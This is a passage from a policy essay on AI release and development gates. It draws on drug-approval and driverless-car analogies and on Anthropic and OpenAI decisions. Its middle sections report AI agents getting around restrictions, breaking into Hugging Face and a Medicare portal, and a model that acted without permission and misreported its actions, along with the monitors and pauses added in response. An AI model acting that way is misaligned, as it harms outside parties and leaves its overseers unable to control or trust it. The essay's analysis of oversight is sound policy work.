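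More seriously, Peltzman measured the benefit of a drug mainly by how much of it people bought. Reason predicted that the FDA would attack this premise, which it called "consumer sovereignty in judging drug effectiveness". The FDA would have had a point, because Congress had passed the law believing that advertising misled doctors, and if it did, sales were a poor measure of what the drugs did for patients. Peltzman checked his results against expert ratings of the drugs and still found a large net cost, so the objection weakens his estimate but doesn't refute it. His 1973 paper also leaves out any effect of the law on safety, which he covered in a longer study. His finding that the law had a net cost is more believable than his estimate of how large that cost was.

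### How strict to be for which disease

Regulators have a reason to favour delay whether or not it is the better choice. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the American free-market foundation FEE, argues that when the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name some of the victims. It places those who die when the FDA delays a good drug in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. AI companies mostly have the opposite bias, because they see lost sales in their accounts at once but may never learn of harm to users.

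In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat look for the standard of proof that would do the least harm overall. A drug trial can make a useless drug look effective (a Type I error) or an effective drug look useless (a Type II error). By convention, regulators accept a 2.5% chance of a Type I error. Lowering that figure means approving fewer useless drugs but rejecting more effective ones, unless the company pays for a larger trial. The researchers use data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to estimate the harm from each error.

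An earlier version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which was usually fatal and had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer, which kills a much smaller share of the people who have it, the best threshold was below the usual 2.5%.

A simpler rule shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a drug works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the harm of giving people one that doesn't. Approval is worthwhile if

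*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, rearranged,

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If patients will soon die without treatment, the harm from a useless drug (*C*) may be only a tenth of the benefit from a good one (*B*). The drug is then worth approving if it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of working. If the patients are fairly well and the drug has nasty side effects, *C* might be twice *B*, and the drug would need more than a 2 in 3 chance of working.

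By the same logic, no single standard of proof suits every AI product. A model that helps doctors choose a treatment for a fatal disease should face an easier test than an image editor, as long as the risk falls on the same patients who might benefit. In the drug calculation, patients bear nearly all the consequences of both errors. When an AI product harms people who get nothing from it, *B* and *C* fall on different people, and a formula that only compares their sizes can't determine whether the exchange is acceptable.

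The harm from delaying an AI model also depends on how long the later steps take. Amodei expects biomedicine to be AI's greatest humanitarian benefit, and he worries more about rules slowing it down than about rules missing its risks. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If a model finds a promising molecule three months late, patients may get the drug three months late, and that delay matters. But a regulator that cut a year from the process would save four times as much time, without anyone having to release a less well-tested model.

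### Driverless cars that are only slightly better

The most dramatic numbers in the argument against waiting come from road deaths. Mark Rosekind, then the top American road safety official, said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how Nidhi Kalra and her colleague David Groves tried to answer his question. Kalra had earlier worked out how many miles of test-driving it takes to prove a car safe.

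*The Enemy of Good*, a report by Kalra and Groves, compares putting driverless cars into wide use when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves tested these three policies in 500 scenarios that varied how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them. The long-run difference could be hundreds of thousands of lives.

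The direct benefit of a car that is 10% safer is small. If such cars did a fifth of the driving in a country with 35,000 road deaths a year, they would save

0.2 × 0.1 × 35,000 = 700

lives a year. The very large totals depend on an assumption that RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* states openly, that putting cars on the road sooner lets them improve more quickly. If early release brought forward by five years the day when cars that are 90% safer do half the driving, it would save

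5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 35,000 = 78,750

lives. If the cars would have improved just as fast in simulations and small trials, those lives would be saved anyway, and only the 700 a year would count in favour of going early.

The model also depends on someone knowing when the cars have become 10% safer. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving, and measuring it to within 10% takes four times as many, or about 35 billion. A regulator that tried to apply the 10% policy before wide release could easily approve a car that was 10% worse.

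Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now has a large enough record to compare with these assumptions. By June 2025 its cars had driven about 96 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's count, they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

Waymo's cars had passed the 75% standard for injuries while they still did a tiny fraction of American driving. The company had started with safety drivers, then removed them in a few areas, then added cities. This staged release was an alternative to both selling a mediocre car to everyone and keeping a good one off the road. It gave Waymo much of the learning that Kalra and Groves expected from early wide use, with far fewer people exposed. But it was slow, and if the cars are as good as the figures indicate, people die every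 year whom a faster expansion would have saved. That makes Rosekind's question more pressing than it was in 2016.

Waymo's own researchers produced these figures and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported to the police, although the company publishes data that others can check. The figures are also not a reliable measure of deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about one fatal accident in 96 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have roughly a one in three chance of driving that far without one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, has long argued that the cars have driven too few miles to establish their death rate. He also objects to judging them by an average, because a car can be safer overall while putting more risk on pedestrians or children.

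Events in 2025 support his second objection. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and the school district reported that they continued to do so after the company changed the software. No child was hurt in those incidents. But the 5% in the opening example depends on the first fix working, and the incidents suggest that it may not.

### Why control gets harder

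Developers can rarely learn what a product does before deciding whether to release it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, and the problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

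Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why he previously supported only disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious risks but couldn't say what form they would take or how to test for them. However, he says Congress can take several years to act, so by the time the disclosed evidence leads to a stricter law, the industry may be larger and harder to control, which is the other half of the dilemma.

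Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after finding a mistake. For an AI developer, this means that how it releases a product can matter as much as when.

A hosted model is the easiest to correct. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch, before many people could have come to rely on it. But a rollback stops only future harm, and can't recover money a fraudster has stolen or remove pictures that have spread to other websites.

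The longer people use a hosted product, the harder it becomes to withdraw. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o with one decision in August 2025, but so many paying subscribers objected that it soon brought the model back for them. A business that has rebuilt its customer service around a model has a similar, less emotional complaint. For someone who has talked to a companion app every night for a year, losing it may be the worst harm the product does. Before users become attached, the developer of such an app should plan how to withdraw it, perhaps by giving notice, reducing use gradually and telling users where to find help.

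Open weights are at the other extreme, because a published model can't be recalled. If it has an ordinary fault, such as bad arithmetic, a corrected version will repair most of the damage, because nearly everyone wants it. If the fault is that the model helps people write malicious software, the people who want that help will keep the old version. Permanence also protects users, since nobody can take the model away from a hospital that depends on it or change the model's personality overnight.

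The opening example roughly shows how much these differences matter. The values in the second column below are invented, and the third column shows how great the potential damage from the flaw would have to be to justify three months of testing.

| Release | Share of the damage that withdrawal can't prevent | Damage at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with a quick rollback | 5% | $12 billion |
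| Hosted, after people depend on it | 50% | $1.2 billion |
| Open weights, deliberate misuse | 100% | $600 million |

A developer that isn't sure can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it can't take published weights back. If it hosts the model for a year, researchers and small companies wait a year to run and modify it themselves, but the developer can still change its mind. That option loses some of its value if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with open weights, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had them.

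### Claude before ChatGPT

When a rival releases a similar product, the company that delays loses more by waiting, while the public loses less benefit and avoids less harm. If the rival sells an equally good and equally flawed product to the same customers during the three months, the public loses no benefit and avoids no harm, but the company that waited loses its sales.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei feared that a launch would set off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic launched Claude to the public in March 2023.

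In a February 2026 podcast interview, reported in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said of the decision to hold Claude back that "probably the world gained a few months". He also said that it was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely cost in billions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that holding Claude back was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". He has since said that Anthropic also gave up much of a several-month lead by keeping Mythos from the public until June 2026.

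The loss was temporary. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI and overtook it in some respects in late 2025 with a tool for programmers, according to a Reuters story republished by Inside Retail. Anthropic also learned some of what a release would have taught it while it waited. Singh recalls in *Anthropic* that a few partners, including Notion and Quora, had been testing Claude for months before the launch.

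It is much harder to say whether the world gained a few months. Amodei's figure presumably compares what happened with what would have happened if Claude had launched in the summer of 2022. Nobody knows whether that launch would have started a race. Claude might have flopped, or OpenAI might have kept to its own timetable.

According to the Reuters story, OpenAI staff had considered launching their chatbot in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to release a product as fast as they could. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If the four people who described this to Reuters are right, Anthropic brought ChatGPT's release forward by about four months just by having a chatbot that rivals could hear about. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* also reports that OpenAI executives feared being upstaged, but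 adds that they wanted users' feedback to improve the next model, a reason they would have had without Anthropic.

So the decision may have slowed the race compared with a summer launch, while the project behind it may have sped the race up compared with Anthropic building no chatbot. The first comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to release a finished model. Critics who told Perrigo that Anthropic adds to competitive pressure by building frontier models at all are making the second.

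The value of a few months' delay also depends on how people use the time. Anthropic says it spent the time on safety research. Governments did little because, as Perrigo notes, ChatGPT's release was what alerted regulators to the risks. An earlier launch might have started the race sooner, but it might also have led to earlier serious hearings.

Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. If AI companies are in that game, a company that holds back mostly just loses customers to its rivals. But a rival that is rushing only because it fears being second might slow down if it could see that the other company was really waiting. OpenAI had no such evidence in 2022, because it had heard rumours of a chatbot but no promise to hold it back.

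One case isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, especially when the accounts come from executives with reputations at stake and from anonymous employees, all speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded. Researchers would need many cases, including some in which a company announced a delay when its rivals had a product ready to launch. They could then check whether the rivals kept to the dates they had planned before the announcement, brought them forward, or waited too. The cases would also have to include companies that held back and went out of business, which are easy to overlook because their founders are rarely interviewed about the decision.

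## Harm done before any release

When a company holds a model back from customers, its staff usually keep using it, as Anthropic's did with the first Claude. Demand gates and evidence gates both control what customers get, so they protect the public only if a model does little harm before release.

### The case against waiting until release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It accepts that testing just before release suits cars and toys, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. But thieves could steal a powerful AI model before release, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could act on goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying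 itself to outside computers. It could act on such goals even during training.

Theft is the hardest of the three to undo. A company can end misuse by customers or staff by switching off their access. But METR points out that once the company has trained a model, the weights remain worth stealing whether or not anyone is using them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes a similar argument in *Why we should regulate AI before development* and cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a case where this has already happened. The example is imperfect because Meta had begun sharing LLaMA with outside researchers before the weights leaked.

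METR still wants developers to test models before release. It thinks these tests can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a hosted model for cyberattacks or a launch spreading knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. It calls the tests probably necessary but not sufficient. It asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure a model's weights before building a stronger one. It also wants them to publish their rules for internal use, since the public bears a risk it may not know about.

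Two years earlier, Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts had made a broader argument in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023). He describes a common type of policy in which a developer builds a system, tests it, and either releases it or sends it back for more work. This is reasonable for a car, because a faulty brake line does not threaten the public until the car is on the road. He argues that it fails for advanced AI because nobody can reliably tell from tests how a finished model will behave after release, and because a capable model might gain influence outside the company during testing.

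If tests on a finished model are unreliable, tests on a half-trained one are unlikely to be better, so moving the same tests earlier would not solve Korzekwa's first problem. An earlier gate would have to depend more on whether the company can contain and monitor the model than on how well the model behaves. In 2023, his second reason rested largely on small experiments and arguments about future systems. By the summer of 2026, real incidents also supported it, though none came near the catastrophe he had in mind.

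### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company had designed the model to work on one problem for a very long time without help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports what else the model did while a limited number of staff were using it.

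This model often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task's instructions called for a public submission, and the model got around its restrictions to make one. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and kept trying after an automated check stopped its first attempt. OpenAI's controls mostly checked single actions, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result no one would have approved.

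OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to better remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews each task as a whole and can pause it until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

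OpenAI concludes that this supports iterative deployment, and it did find the problem while few people had the model. But a critic could use the same facts to argue that a model should have to meet a condition before internal use. The first users had the model before OpenAI had a monitor suited to it, the public submission was out before the pause, and the company alone decided when the model was safe enough to switch back on. The two readings are compatible, because staged release can work inside a company as well as outside it if someone sets a condition for the first stage too.

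### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day before OpenAI published that account, one of its security alerts flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The activity came from other models, in tests where OpenAI had deliberately left the new safeguards off.

Those models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its agents copied some private test data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners.

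Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring and stopped it. When it told the public on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

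No release gate could have prevented this, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A customer's version might also have been much safer than the one under test. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attacks on the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

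The harm came from an attempt to gather safety evidence. OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards to measure the full extent and danger of their hacking skills. A developer that runs more tests of this kind to satisfy a regulator also creates more chances for an accident, unless it makes the test environment more secure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of this, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would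 have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The company deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts.

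Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse the attack with released commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and June, which are the most relevant to whether the company should have stopped earlier.

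### The Medicare portal

The second incident did less damage, but the people affected took far longer to hear about it. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian health spending got into parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without permission. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

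OpenAI said the agent that accessed the Australian Medicare portal was taking part in an internal evaluation. The company discovered the access in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to a general mailbox, and that the message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre. The public learned of the access on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

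Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay. But the government's own systems had missed the intrusion too, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why. The government ordered a review of how it handles such incidents and asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI notified the organisations affected and offered them technical help.

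These two incidents don't show how often models harm outsiders before release. OpenAI found the second only because it went looking after the first, so other companies may have similar cases in their records that nobody has searched for. The incidents also provide little evidence about theft or misuse by staff, the other two dangers on METR's list.

### Gates on training and internal use

Amodei's proposals changed during 2026, reflecting these events. In June he wanted developers to secure their whole development environment, but he proposed giving the government power only to block or deter deployment. On 30 November he asked for gates well before deployment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

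A frontier company would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began training the model or using it internally. Testing would still be mandatory, but regulators could now block training or internal use, as well as release, if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

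Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic had committed to this in September. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator with this access at OpenAI could have read the May warnings without waiting for an invitation to study one week in July.

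The last part of Amodei's proposal is a waiting period, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without people taking part. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

### What the gates would cost

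The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it makes work on the next model *s* times as fast as the old model did, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. The company can carry on with the old model in the meantime. In *w* days it gets through work that the new model would have finished in *w*/*s*, so the next model arrives late by

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*)

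days, provided that the work would have lasted longer than the wait anyway. The table gives the delay in days for three invented values of *s*.

| Research with the new model is | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times as fast | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 times as fast | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The wait therefore delays progress fairly little while models are modest helpers, but by nearly its full length once they do most of the work. This suits a rule aimed at runaway progress, though it is less welcome to a company that thinks a rival will ignore the rule.

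Fourteen days looks too short to find a problem like OpenAI's. About eight weeks passed between the first sign of unauthorised internet access in late May and the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. The Medicare access went undiscovered for at least six weeks. Better monitoring should shorten these times. But a wait of any length would not have stopped either incident, because companies could still test the model while they waited. Someone could also still steal the model.

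OpenAI says its security changes after July also came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A government would need enough skilled staff to check such measures. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a plan for mandatory tests before release by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. Under the plan, a developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. The institute concludes that such a gate can be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. Gates on training and internal use would add to the agency's work, but the institute counts only about five frontier developers, so the task would be more manageable than inspecting a whole industry.

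Companies may also comply in form only. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but thinks a reluctant company could probably game any requirement. He adds that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and so escapes the 14-day rule. This is a weakness, since teaching a model to follow instructions over a long task makes it both safer and more useful. The same problem would arise on a larger scale if several countries agreed to slow down. Scientific American reported in June that Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if all the leading developers joined and could credibly show they had slowed.

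Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that a developer worried about self-improvement should stop using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He argues that reserving the model for its maker concentrates power, though he doesn't want to slow progress himself. His rule would restrain the leading developer, but rivals could use the model to catch up and then overtake it. It would also give the public a powerful model early, when there is the least evidence about what it does. By contrast, Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

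Embedded evaluators could answer part of the complaint about the 14-day rule without seeing a company's most valuable secrets. They would need to know when training finished, which projects used the new model during the wait, and why the company classed each one as safety work. They could then publish how many classifications they disagreed with.

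## Whether a safety requirement holds when demand is strong

When people want a product that fails its safety tests, the company that wrote the tests and will earn the revenue usually decides whether to release it. An evaluator can publish a disagreement, but that does not stop the release.

It doesn't have to lie to let a bad model through. Suppose a test is noisy enough to pass an unsafe model one time in five. If the company makes a small change after each failure and tries again, up to five times, the chance that the model passes at least once is

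1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or two in three, assuming that the changes fix nothing and the attempts are independent. A team that double-checks bad results and accepts good ones makes a milder form of the same mistake. Strong demand makes both more tempting, since every failed test delays more revenue. Sometimes the company simply overrules its doubts, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

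### Less time to test

Leaving less time for the tests can also weaken a requirement, even if its wording stays the same. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

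The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

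The public record of how long outside testers get is patchy. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to help collect the published figures, and advises readers to check the original sources. The table gives some of the figures.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
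| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before the launch. The later figures show no steady decline, and the testing period for GPT-5 was three times as long as for GPT-4.5. The figures also cover only tests whose length was published.

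A short test isn't always poor. Testers who have already built their tasks can run them on a new model much faster, and a slight revision of an old model needs less work. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5, where METR got access four weeks before release, came near that.

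### Anthropic's changed pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for stronger models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* compares this approach to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before they release a product. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model that needed level 3.

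Anthropic reached level 3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which its evaluators thought might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current version specified which capabilities would require level 4. It had not written the "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised. This was a retreat, but a limited one, because Opus 4 still had the level 3 protections.

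The more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's explanation in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that its tests had given less clear answers than it expected. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios, the company would still delay dangerous AI, but only while it believed it had "a significant lead".

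Under the new condition, the same test result could hold a model back in March but not in June if a rival caught up in between. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. The company may be right that pausing while its rivals continue would make the world less safe, but this exception weakens the safety requirement most when competition is strong, which is when people most need it.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends changing such policies often, comparing them to a startup's minimum viable product. He thinks companies should try rough safety standards now and improve them as they learn, because mature ones could take decades of research. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its policy and whether it settles the questions it has left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.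 His argument is a good reason to accept it when a company rewrites a test that measured the wrong thing. It is a weaker defence of a company that drops a commitment because its rivals haven't made the same one, since the company could have foreseen that when it made the commitment.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle complicated tasks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex with less human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

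The model sometimes carried on without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It also did not always disclose what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today.

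The model had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished, which may help explain the failure. Jain described a trade-off between the two problems. It could arise because a model that learns to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

This is the clearest public case of evidence overriding a planned launch. OpenAI had a product, a planned release month and a developer conference the next day where it could have shown the model. The company was also not reacting to harm that this model had done. Days earlier it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent ran on a different model.

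However, the decision probably cost OpenAI less than it seems, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI gave up only the extra income from an improvement. An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Programmers would be unhappy to learn that it never ran the tests it claimed to have run, so demand for the model might soon have fallen anyway. The case would be stronger evidence that a safety requirement holds when demand is strong if the fault had harmed only people who don't use the model.

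OpenAI has not published the scores or the passing mark, so nobody outside the company can tell how far short the model fell or whether the mark was set beforehand. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail.

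### Anthropic's November delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 disclosed several delays at Anthropic, and news reports conflated them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage about releases. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

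The six-week delay was to the training of Anthropic's next model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted it. Johnson's opening, however, describes a six-week delay to a public release. Only the postponed releases are cases of a safety requirement holding back a product that customers might otherwise already have had.

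Amodei gave a reason for those postponements, but outsiders have no list of the models, classifier scores or original launch dates to check it against. Anthropic had also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and objects that outsiders cannot verify the training delay either.

Anthropic's October share prospectus, in which a false statement could have had legal consequences, provides some evidence for the training delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new base model, which was probably the same delay. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

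### What the share price shows

Anthropic had been trading on the Nasdaq for eleven days when the essay appeared. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. Much else happened that day, so the rise does not by itself show that investors reward safety.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, lists three other possible causes: reports of an upcoming announcement about encryption, speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and the shares' entry into the MSCI global indexes at that day's close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. AI shares in general were also recovering, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic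 Stock Is Up Today* (2026).

Large moves were normal for this share. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, gives a low of $73.85 in the previous week and a price of $91.88 at Friday's close, a rise of 24% within days with no essay to explain it. The index purchases may not explain Monday's rise either, since SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

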